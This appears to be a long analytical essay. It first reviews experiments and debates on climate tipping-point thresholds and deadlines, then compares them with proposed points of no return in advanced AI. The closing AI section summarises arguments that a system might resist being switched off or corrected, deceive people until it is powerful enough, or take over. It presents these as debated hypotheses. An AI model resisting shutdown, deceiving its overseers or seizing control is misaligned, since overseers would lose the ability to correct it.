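If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, better science might solve it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six played ten rounds with $40 each and lost 90% of their remaining money if they missed the threshold. They made proposals and pledges at the start and again halfway through. In three of the four versions, the threshold could initially be anywhere from $0 to $240. Two of these then brought a surprise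 warning before round 6 that narrowed the range:

| Threshold | Average given by a group | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 (70% narrower) | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 (90% narrower) | $124 | 61% |

Only the more precise warning significantly increased giving in the second half of the game, bringing total contributions up to the level of the groups that had known the threshold from the start. The improvement in the chance of success, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each version, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

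The 42% makes cooperation under wide uncertainty look better than it did in the poker-chip game, where almost every group was certain to fail, but part of the difference comes from the ranges of possible thresholds. When the threshold may be as low as zero, every dollar raises the chance of success, so a group that gives $101 out of a possible $240 has a 42% chance. In the poker-chip game, the first 100 chips did not raise the chance at all. Players in the Australian game could also see one another's contributions over ten rounds, which may have helped them to keep giving.

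Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten gave the $132 that would have made them safe. Split equally, that was $22 each, $2 more than each player's share of $120. The players mostly aimed for the middle of the range and accepted a large risk of disaster to save very little money.

A real warning might also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, studied this with 750 online players in Britain. They formed groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 apiece, and could give up to four a round for ten rounds. Missing the threshold again cost 90% of whatever was left. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was really around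 150. Because the draw of the threshold involves luck, the best comparison is how many groups gave at least the expected amount:

| Threshold in tokens | Gave at least 100 | Gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | Not applicable |
| 50–150 | 80% | Not applicable |
| 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 96% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

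(Hurlstone and colleagues print 90% where the table has 96%. No whole number of groups out of 25 makes 90%, and their significance test fits 24.)

Warned groups gave much more in the second half than groups that faced either uncertain range throughout. Most warned groups passed the old expected threshold of 100 tokens, but about two thirds or more still fell short of the new one. They did not do significantly better than groups that faced the range of 100–200 from the start.

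When the warning came, these groups had little room to catch up. Five players could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group with fewer than 50 tokens at halfway could no longer reach 150. A group with 60 needed to give 90 of the remaining 100. The game therefore had its own point of no return, which a group could pass before anyone knew about the higher threshold.

When groups knew the threshold exactly, all of them succeeded at 100 tokens, but only 64% did at 150. An equal share of the higher threshold was 30 tokens, which left each player with 10, compared with 20 at the lower threshold. Players would keep four tokens if nobody gave anything, so cooperation was still worthwhile at 150, but by much less than at 100.

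Also surprisingly, uncertainty did not reduce contributions at the lower threshold. Groups facing a range of 50–150 gave about as much as those facing exactly 100, and the difference in success, 80% versus 100%, was borderline statistically significant. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that their range was too narrow to have the usual effect. This can be only part of the explanation, because a range of the same width destroyed cooperation in the poker-chip game. That game had different costs and a different number of rounds, and evidently such details can matter as much as the uncertainty itself.

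### From players to governments

The success rates are poor predictors of what governments will do because they depend on numbers the researchers chose. Raising the required contribution from half of the players' tokens to three quarters lowered success from 100% to 64%, and nobody knows which requirement is closer to the burden countries face. The players also had little at stake. Hurlstone and colleagues report that players in the 2026 study earned an average of £18.73 for a session of about 25 minutes.

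Uncertainty also lowered success at the higher threshold among the online players, who were aged 18 to 79, so the use of students in other experiments is less of a concern. A more serious limitation is that the players were equals who decided for themselves and knew the odds. Governments differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, argue about the odds, and answer to voters who may not live to see the worst damage. These differences probably make cooperation harder, but governments also negotiate for decades and can punish free-riders, which most of these players could not do.

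Comparisons between versions of the same game are more informative, because the players and stakes are alike and only the uncertainty changes. They are good evidence that vague thresholds weaken cooperation, but they don't establish nearly as well how precise the science must be. If the required precision is anything like 10%, climate science is far from providing it, as the wide range of threshold estimates for the Atlantic circulation shows.

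Barrett and Dannenberg noted that their results resemble the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. The resemblance is weak evidence that an uncertain threshold was to blame, because ordinary free-riding would have produced much the same accord. Even in their game without a threshold, only a third of players bought as many chips as they had pledged.

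They advised negotiators to rely less on fear of the threshold and more on the design of treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for example, restricts trade in the substances it controls with countries that haven't joined. If a country loses more from those restrictions than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as enough others do. Trade restrictions thus create the same incentive as a known threshold, and governments can adopt them without waiting for scientists to locate one.

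## Climate deadlines and their critics

Nobody knows exactly where most climate thresholds lie, but campaigners, politicians and some scientists have often told the public how many years are left to act. In 2006, the former US vice president Al Gore said the world had 10 years to take drastic measures before it reached a point of no return. The same year, the British prime minister Tony Blair said 10 to 15 years remained to avoid catastrophic tipping points. The geographer Mike Hulme named this habit in *Deadline-ism* (2016), just after one such deadline had expired.

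### One hundred months

On 1 August 2008, the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a public clock that would run for 100 months, until December 2016. The campaign's technical note, *One Hundred Months* (2008), gives the end date two meanings. After that date, it would be "no longer likely" that people could avert potentially irreversible climate change. The world could also be "beyond our climate's tipping point, the point of no return".

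Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) explains the calculation. The campaigners began with a 2006 analysis that linked the 2°C limit to a greenhouse gas concentration of 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent. Starting from the 2007 concentration, they worked out when the total would reach 400 if emissions grew by 3.3% a year and influences such as sunlight and aerosol particles did not change. To allow for feedbacks, they added 19 parts per million by the end of the century, the lowest of 11 model estimates, which went up to 200.

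The IPCC calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. The clock was therefore counting down to the moment when the chance of staying below 2°C fell under about two in three. A 65% chance is slightly worse than a 67% chance, but nothing irreversible happens between them. "No longer likely" is also easily confused with "unlikely", which the IPCC uses for a probability of at most one in three. Even Carbon Brief, in a careful account, substitutes one for the other.

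Some supporters knew the date had a weak scientific basis. In October 2012, 50 politicians, campaigners and think-tank staff signed an open letter giving the world 50 more months. One of them, Joe Smith of the Open University, told Carbon Brief that he did not think science could specify when the climate passes a critical threshold. He saw any definition of dangerous climate change as a political act, and thought urgency belonged in politics.

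Andrew Simms, who had devised the countdown with the climate scientist Viki Johnson, began to play down its end a year in advance. In *Paris talks make the climate clock tick loudly but it never stops*, published on the Policy Research in Macroeconomics website, Simms wrote that it was never a countdown to an explosion, and that safety lines in the atmosphere depend on how much risk people will tolerate. When the date arrived, Hulme saw no meaningful sense in which staying below 2°C had been likely a week earlier but no longer was. A month later, in *Crossing the Carbon Rubicon*, Simms (2017) accepted that nobody knows exactly at what point warming starts to feed on itself. But Simms had not become more hopeful. New Weather Institute's *‘A cat in hell’s chance’* (2017) introduced his look back at the campaign by reporting that leading climate scientists expected the world to miss the 2°C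 target.

### Three years

Other warnings set a deadline of 2020. In late 2016, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) called greater ambition before 2020 "likely the last chance" to keep the 1.5°C limit within reach, as Carbon Brief reported. Rahmstorf and Levermann (2017) argued in *Why global emissions must peak by 2020* that the Paris goals were realistic only if emissions peaked by that year. A World Economic Forum article (2017) described 2020, the date chosen by the Mission 2020 campaign, as the last point at which people could reverse their effects on the climate.

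Christiana Figueres, who had led the United Nations climate body when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, founded the campaign. *We have three years to stabilize the climate, let's go*, an essay she and several co-authors published in *Nature* in June 2017, set out the reasoning. To meet the Paris goals, the world could emit between 150 and 1,050 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 41 billion tonnes a year, it would use up the midpoint, 600 billion, in about 15 years. If emissions stayed level until then, they would have to drop to almost nothing at once, so the decline had to start early enough to be gradual.

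Under a budget of 600 billion tonnes, each year of delay at level emissions takes two years off the time available to cut emissions to zero, with no sudden change at 2020. Three more years of level emissions would use 123 billion tonnes and leave about 23 years for a straight-line decline. Eight more years would leave only about 13. The choice of 2020 was a judgement about how fast the world economy could change. Figueres and her co-authors found that a more lenient budget of 800 billion tonnes would allow about ten more years, at a significant risk of exceeding even 2°C.

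They also set milestones for 2020, which they admitted might be "visionary at best, unrealistic at worst". In June 2020 the environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds checked them in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020):

| Milestone for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
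| Cities upgrade at least 3% of their buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
| No approvals of coal-fired plants beyond 2020 | 68 gigawatts of new coal capacity (2019) |
| At least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| A green bond market of more than $810 billion a year | Perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

The world was on course to miss every milestone that Reynolds could measure. It still met the main target because the coronavirus pandemic reduced emissions in 2020, but by mid-June emissions were back to within 5% of their 2019 average.

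According to the printed essay, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not start a lasting decline by 2020. This looks about right for 1.5°C, since scientists now expect the world to overshoot that limit. But such a deadline can still mislead people about what follows, because missing 1.5°C does not make it less useful to stay below 1.7°C.

### Twelve years

The best-known climate deadline came from an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, published in October 2018. It took several steps to get from the science to the slogan:

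1. In IPCC's *Headline Statements from the Summary for Policymakers* (2018), the panel estimated that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate.
2. The panel also described model pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In these, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.
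3. *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".
4. Campaigners told the public that the IPCC had given the world 12 years before an irreversible slide into climate chaos.
5. In January 2019, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people feared that "the world is going to end" in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change.

2030 appears in both of the panel's findings, for unrelated reasons. In the temperature forecast, it is the early end of a range that ran from 12 to 34 years after 2018. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace the slogan to this range in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*. In the emissions pathways, 2030 is a milestone on the way to net zero. An Associated Press fact-check quoted by The Washington Times explained that the IPCC used 2030 as a benchmark because countries had pledged emission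 cuts by then. The slogan merged the two findings, turning a date by which warming might reach 1.5°C into the last date for preventing a catastrophe.

In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, the physicist Myles Allen (2019), a lead author of the IPCC report, wrote that warming had just passed 1°C and was growing by a little over 0.2°C a decade, so it would reach 1.5°C around 2040. For it to reach 1.5°C by 2030, warming would have to be at 1.2°C already and growing by 0.25°C a decade, which was possible but not the best estimate. Even then, he wrote, the extra quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers striking from school over the climate.

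In the panel's pathways for staying below 1.5°C, emissions fall by about half within 12 years, so the cuts have to begin at once rather than at the end of that period. Even with those cuts, the chance of staying below 1.5°C is between one in two and two in three, according to Allen. The cuts are slower in most of the panel's pathways for staying below 2°C, where emissions fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

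Asayama and colleagues see the 12 years as the end of a much longer process. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining it. From the mid-1990s, they increasingly took 2°C of warming as the limit. Scientists then found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, so they could convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget. Dividing the budget by current emissions gives the number of years left, which universities began to display on countdown clocks. Each step made the danger easier to picture but added an assumption. Converting the budget into years assumes that emissions stay the same, although the clocks are meant to make people cut them.

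*The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) quotes a later headline that shortened the 12-year deadline to 18 months: "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months."

### The case for deadlines and tipping points

Supporters of the 12-year deadline can defend it as a statement about lead time. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, a September 2019 *New York Times* article, Wagner and Samaras called the deadline wrong because the world would not end in 2030 and headline writers had dropped the words "about" and "around", but also right because infrastructure lasts so long. A car sold in 2020 may still be on the road in 2040, and some American coal plants from the 1950s were still running. Wagner and Samaras thought that 10 to 12 years was close enough to focus people's minds but long enough to allow large changes. They also wrote that it would never be too late to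 reduce emissions, a point missing from most deadline slogans.

Some of Ocasio-Cortez's defenders thought the scientists who objected were being pedantic. ThinkProgress, a left-leaning American news site, argued that she had made exactly the same point as the IPCC. This goes too far, since the IPCC did not predict the end of the world. Her spokesman offered a more modest defence in Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), saying that people could quibble about the wording but climate change was already affecting lives.

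The case for talking about tipping points is partly separate from the case for deadlines, because people can describe a threshold without saying when it will be crossed. In 2008, Tim Lenton and colleagues warned that smooth projections could lull society "into a false sense of security". If the climate contains thresholds, people who hear only about gradual warming will underestimate the risk. A writer at Tax Research UK made the same complaint about Allen, who had suggested that parents set money aside for their children to clean up the carbon dioxide. The writer objected that a trust fund cannot put methane back into frozen ground.

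Thresholds can also help governments choose between policies. Lenton and Schellnhuber argued in 2007 that policymakers could exclude any strategy that clearly failed to avert the risk of tipping. This works well if scientists know roughly where the tipping point is. When the estimated range is as wide as it is for the Atlantic circulation, almost every strategy leaves some risk, so the test excludes either all of them or none.

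The boldest argument is that setting a deadline can help make it achievable. The Global Tipping Points reports pair warnings about the climate with hopes for positive social tipping points, such as when growing sales of electric cars make them cheaper and more familiar. In the Potsdam Institute's *Turning the Climate Tide by 2020* (2017), Schellnhuber compared a rule for repeatedly halving emissions to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power about every two years. Companies planned around Moore's law, which helped keep it true, and Schellnhuber hoped a shared schedule for emissions would become self-fulfilling in the same way. The milestones for 2020 show that announcing a schedule is not enough, though some of the technologies grew quickly.

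### What the critics object to

Gavin Schmidt had defended the lead-time reading of Hansen's ten years, but in 2019 he told Axios that "all the time-limited frames are bullshit." He objected to the idea that some temperature or total of emissions separates "fine" from "catastrophic", because the harm rises steadily with emissions. Kopp and colleagues found this false precision in the common phrase "the 1.5°C tipping point", and cite interviews and surveys in which participants in the 2017 climate negotiations confused political targets with physical thresholds. They write that an enormous effort to stop at 1.49°C might make sense if scientists knew that ice sheets and reefs would be lost at exactly 1.50°C, but scientists don't know this.

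Scientists may also lose credibility if a deadline passes without visible disaster. Reynolds lists predictions that opponents of environmental policy still use, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warning in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) reports a similar worry, that sceptics would use the 12-year deadline against climate science if the world approached 2030 more or less safely. Campaigners who respond by moving the date make this worse. Scientists lose credibility even if they did not set the deadline, which is why Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge it openly.

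Deadlines can also make the people who believe them fatalistic. Someone convinced that 2030 is the last chance to act would see no reason to act in 2031. Hulme compared climate deadlines to religious predictions of the end of the world, which stop motivating believers once the date passes. He would rather people acted from care or duty than from a claim to know what will happen at a particular moment. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, worried instead that people might relax at first because twelve years can sound like a long time.

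Deadlines can also make drastic measures look reasonable. Asayama and colleagues point out that governments short of time may try to extend a deadline instead of meeting it, for example by using reflective particles for solar geoengineering. This could hold warming below 1.5°C without reducing carbon dioxide, but the world could make up for the delay only by removing vast amounts of carbon later. Asayama and colleagues also fear that politicians could use the language of emergency to justify authoritarian government. Kopp and colleagues add that knowing a threshold is near matters only if someone would act differently as a result. For most climate tipping points, the only proposals beyond faster emission cuts and ordinary adaptation are forms of geoengineering.

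People who want less climate policy can also use the language of tipping points. In December 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences".

The remaining criticism is that a threshold draws attention away from the harm above and below it. Allen thought it was a myth that everyone faces climate change together. People in some places were already suffering badly below 1.5°C, and he worried more about the injustices of going from two to three degrees of warming than about reaching five. Asayama and colleagues similarly argue that if success means meeting a date, governments will favour measures that meet the target in time and give less thought to whether those measures are fair or will last.

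Lenton told Grist, an American environmental magazine, by email that the paper by Kopp and colleagues misrepresented his group's efforts to define tipping points clearly and could mislead readers into thinking that tipping points do not exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. He was also sad to see climate researchers arguing with each other instead of working together against a well-organised opposition. His complaint about misleading readers applies more to the paper's title than to its contents, since Kopp and colleagues think ice-sheet loss and a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation deserve serious study, though they would call them "potential surprises".

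The two sides also overlap. Michael Oppenheimer, who co-wrote the paper with Kopp and colleagues, had signed the three-year essay in 2017. These positions are consistent, because the essay set a date for a policy target and the paper objects to confusing such targets with physical thresholds.

### What surveys and experiments have found

Most of these arguments include predictions about how people respond to warnings, and researchers have tested a few of these predictions. Bellamy (2023) summarises the early results, which are mixed. After seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down, 404 cinema-goers were more concerned about climate change but thought abrupt change less likely and further off. In a 2011 survey of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, Bellamy and Hulme found that people with egalitarian values worried most about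 tipping points. They also found a strong fatalistic narrative of helplessness and collapse.

A survey cannot show that talk of tipping points causes fatalism, because people who already feel helpless may be drawn to the idea of tipping points. A 2022 online experiment with 381 people, cited by Bellamy and by Kopp and colleagues, came closer to testing this. Some participants read that warming would bring continuous change if emissions stayed the same, and saw a graph with a straight line. Others read that the climate would change abruptly once it passed certain thresholds, and saw a curve that bent upwards.

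The second group thought abrupt changes more likely, so they had understood the message. But they did not see climate change as more catastrophic or less controllable than the first group did, and the groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought action could be. Participants who read either message were willing to donate more to environmental organisations than those who read nothing about the climate. The result counts equally against the hope that tipping points create extra urgency and the fear that they create fatalism. The study could have missed small effects, because the researchers chose a sample only large enough to detect small-to-medium ones.

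Norwegians responded much the same way. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, found that only 13% of respondents could name an example or a characteristic of a climate tipping point. Information about tipping points raised concern slightly more than general information about climate change, but the effects were very small. Nadeau and colleagues also describe a study in which people involved in climate negotiations played a game about tipping points. Participants' answers to open questions suggested more concern afterwards, but their concern scores did not rise significantly, possibly because they were already very worried.

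The strongest evidence for the critics is Bellamy's own survey of the British public. According to Kopp and colleagues, he found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts about whether society could respond to them effectively. Those doubts may be partly justified, since an ice sheet that has started to collapse is hard to save.

Kopp and colleagues offer as untested hypotheses their claims that talk of tipping points promotes fear and doomism, and that scientists may lose credibility if no obvious tipping point appears at 1.5°C. But they think the evidence that the language confuses people is already strong enough to justify changing it. That is reasonable, and it needs much less support than the claim that the language paralyses people. Their explanation for why the language fails to produce action is also plausible. Governments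 tend to change policy after a visible crisis, as New York City did after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but nobody will be able to identify the day the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to collapse.

None of these studies tested a deadline. The messages in the 2022 experiment described thresholds but gave no date, so the experiment cannot show how people react to a deadline such as "12 years", or how they react after the deadline passes. Kopp and colleagues base their argument about lost credibility on research into false weather alarms, where the forecaster and the outcome are much easier to identify.

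Past deadlines offer only a weak test of whether a missed date makes people less responsive to later ones. The 100-month clock ran out quietly in 2016. Less than two years later, according to Asayama and colleagues, headlines about a 12-year deadline prompted calls for radical action that included school strikes, civil disobedience by Extinction Rebellion and a declaration of climate emergency by the British parliament. The expired deadline evidently did not stop people from responding to the new one. Perhaps few of them had heard of the earlier deadline, and the people most likely to remember missed dates are those who already distrust climate science.

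### Talking about 1.5°C after passing it

The usual alternative to a deadline is the argument that every fraction of a degree matters. Kate Marvel, a NASA climate scientist, told Axios that climate change is "a slope we slide down" and not a cliff. The IPCC's 2018 special report had also described a slope. It judged the risks at 1.5°C to be higher than they were then but lower than at 2°C, and expected about 0.1 metres less sea-level rise by 2100 at the lower temperature. On the day the report came out, the United Nations secretary-general warned that "we are running out of time" but also stressed how much difference half a degree makes (Guterres, 2018, *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report*).

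Allen estimated the cost of delay. Every year without emission cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that somebody may later have to remove from the air. At £200 a tonne, towards the lower end of his range of £150–500, that comes to £8 trillion a year, roughly what the world then spent on energy. Because each year of delay adds to the cost, the reason to act now will still apply next year.

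People can talk this way and still accept that tipping points exist, since expected harm also rises gradually when nobody knows where a threshold lies. The message is less helpful to negotiators because it gives countries no common number to aim for, and Kopp and colleagues accept that precise targets are useful as milestones. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* quotes a compromise from the scientific review that preceded the Paris Agreement. The review found that 2°C was not a "guardrail" below which everyone would be safe, and recommended pushing the "defence line" as low as possible.

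In 2024, the global average temperature for a calendar year was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time. Two studies soon argued that this was probably the start of a long-term breach, and one commentary on them described a "frightening new phase". In an interview with Grist (2025), Hulme replied that no scientific analysis had found a cliff edge at 1.5°C. He thought the target had always been about 99% impossible, and feared that people who had treated it as the limit of safety would now become cynical or give up. He suggested treating climate goals more like the United Nations' development goals, which countries are supposed to meet by 2030. If countries miss that deadline, nobody will conclude that it is too late to reduce poverty or provide sanitation.

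Official language has moved in that direction while keeping the 1.5°C figure. In 2016 UNEP described the last chance to keep warming to 1.5°C, and ten years later it warned about the effects of staying above it. Asayama and colleagues had foreseen this in 2019. They pointed out that a carbon budget can be defined as lasting until the world first exceeds a limit or until it comes back below it, and that the second definition gives policymakers more time and lets them avoid admitting failure. The change is partly justified, because many slow systems can survive a short overshoot. But a promise to return below 1.5°C late in the century is very hard for today's voters to check, and most of the politicians who make it will have left office long before the outcome is known.

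## What could become irreversible in the development of advanced AI

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about what could become irreversible. They have proposed at least five irreversible steps: publishing a powerful model, losing control of one, letting AI research outpace human response, locking in a regime or a set of values, and slowly losing influence as AI systems run more of society. Climate scientists, by contrast, mostly agree on what might tip, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, though they disagree about where the thresholds lie.

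### Publishing a model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot get the copies back, so publishing the weights is an irreversible step with an exact date. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt most predictions of AI catastrophe, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they accept that nobody can control how published weights spread.

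Whether publishing a model does lasting harm depends on what the model can do and how soon others could get the same abilities. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months, a developer who holds back keeps the choice open for only four months. The delay is still valuable if people use it to repair software the model could help attack.

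There is very strong evidence that publishing a model is irreversible. Showing that it would be catastrophic requires testing each model, and a model that is harmless today may become dangerous once people learn how to make it more capable.

### Losing control

The threshold is crossed when an AI system can stop people from switching it off or changing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of this, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

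The usual argument rests on two claims, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) sets out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. One is that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including a harmful or pointless one. The other is that a system can achieve most goals more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would therefore have a reason to resist anyone trying to stop it. If it were also much more capable than people, they could correct it only if it cooperated, and its goal would give it no reason to do so. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks how people could control something they can "neither understand nor predict".

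Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would never get that far. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would soon be taken back for repairs, and companies give machines important work only after they have done well at less important work. An obvious objection is that a system might deceive people by behaving well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

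The disagreement is largely about whether good behaviour in a system that cannot take over predicts good behaviour in one that can. No safe test fully reproduces the conditions in which a system could take over, so a good safety record is less reassuring here than it is for aircraft. But the evidence that a system would take over is just as indirect. The claim that an intelligent system could have any goal does not show how likely training is to produce a dangerous one.

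### AI research that outruns its overseers

Aguirre places another threshold at the point where AI systems match human researchers at AI research. He expects that after this point, better AI will produce still better AI in a runaway process, which he thinks may have already begun.

Whether AI progress runs away depends on whether each improvement comes faster than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capability first doubles in 12 months. If every later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If every later doubling takes 20% more time, they take about 26 years. In the faster case, a law drafted from the start and passed two years later would apply to AI about five times as capable as when drafting began. A second law, begun then and also taking two years, would apply to AI about 30 times as capable as when its own drafting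 began.

The faster case cannot continue for long, because the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years. Something would slow it down, such as a shortage of computer chips or the time that experiments take. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan expect such bottlenecks to prevent a runaway, but they say they could be wrong and want early warning systems for one.

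Rapid progress is not irreversible in itself, because people could still turn the computers off. But it makes the other steps on the list harder to prevent, because it leaves less time for protective measures that still take just as long to prepare. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade, even if AI never speeds up its own development.

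### Locking in a regime or its values

Unlike loss of control, lock-in can happen because developers succeed in making AI do what they intend. A ruler or government could then use obedient AI to make its power or values last.

The standard definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and points out that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects of history.

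MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world might lock in a constitution. It would train an AGI to enforce the text, put military and police robots under the same rules, and store copies of the AGI in several places. If later versions might have drifted from their original goals, the government could reload the first version to check them. This would be like summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution.

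Past regimes fell because rulers died, their successors had other values, subjects rebelled, rivals invaded, or new technology upset the balance of power. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these causes. A dictator might survive as a digital copy, fill the army with more copies, and design a population that had no wish to rebel. A group that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything it could, no new invention would disrupt it.

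None of this has to be possible at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it lasts forever depends on how its risk of falling changes over time. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. The point of no return could therefore come decades before anyone builds the technology that makes the regime permanent. MacAskill thinks a group could already reach escape velocity.

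The evidence for lock-in is thin. Nobody has run an institution of this kind, and societies have kept changing throughout recorded history. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that change can end, but gives no reason to expect that it will. The writer Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names it as a weak point and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

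Lock-in is also not always a catastrophe, and whether it is an existential risk depends on what gets locked in. MacAskill's closest historical example is the United States Constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' liberal values for more than two centuries, though in modified form.

### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any single AI breakthrough or hostile system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, employers replace their workers with it, and people can no longer afford what they need to live. Many systems and companies contribute to the loss, and no single event defines it.

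Going back might be hard because nobody could do it alone. A company that rehired people would lose business to competitors that hadn't, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to listen to them. These obstacles don't prove that going back is impossible. Societies did improve the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution, though it took decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress paused, people would have more time to notice what they were losing.

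Kasirzadeh questions whether an AI catastrophe needs a single threshold. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her imagined world of 2040 combines disruptions that society might have coped with individually: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated evidence has ruined public debate, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids.

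Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. The equation for a system that can tip, dx/dt = x − x³ + p, shows how a similar process could work, because the shock needed to push the system over the boundary shrinks as the driver p rises:

| Driver p | Smallest sudden shock that tips the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | 0.11 |

A shock of 0.5 does no lasting damage when p is 0 but tips the system when p is 0.30. When the system collapses therefore depends on both how weak it has become and when a large enough shock arrives. There is still a boundary, but it does not correspond to a single level of AI use. Nobody has such an equation for a society, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to others.

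Narayanan and Kapoor take many of the same harms very seriously, including mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press, but think they are unlikely to become existential. The historical record does not show whether they are right, because no society has ever handed most of its work and decisions to machines.

### The date when influence is lost

Whichever irreversible step comes first, Kokotajlo would date it to when people lose the influence needed to prevent it. One of his examples is a contained superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align. Two others don't require a superhuman system. In the first, fairly limited AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was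 weaker. In the second, AI is good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government or company will take the danger seriously. He adds that influence may fade over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the decline may already have begun.

Gabriel Alfour later distinguished two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but will not, because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on the systems. Alfour thinks the soft point is about as hard to recover from as the hard one and likely to come first. A minor case of such attachment occurred in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o and then restored it for paying users who missed it. The company could still have switched the model off, so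 the episode is evidence only of reluctance.

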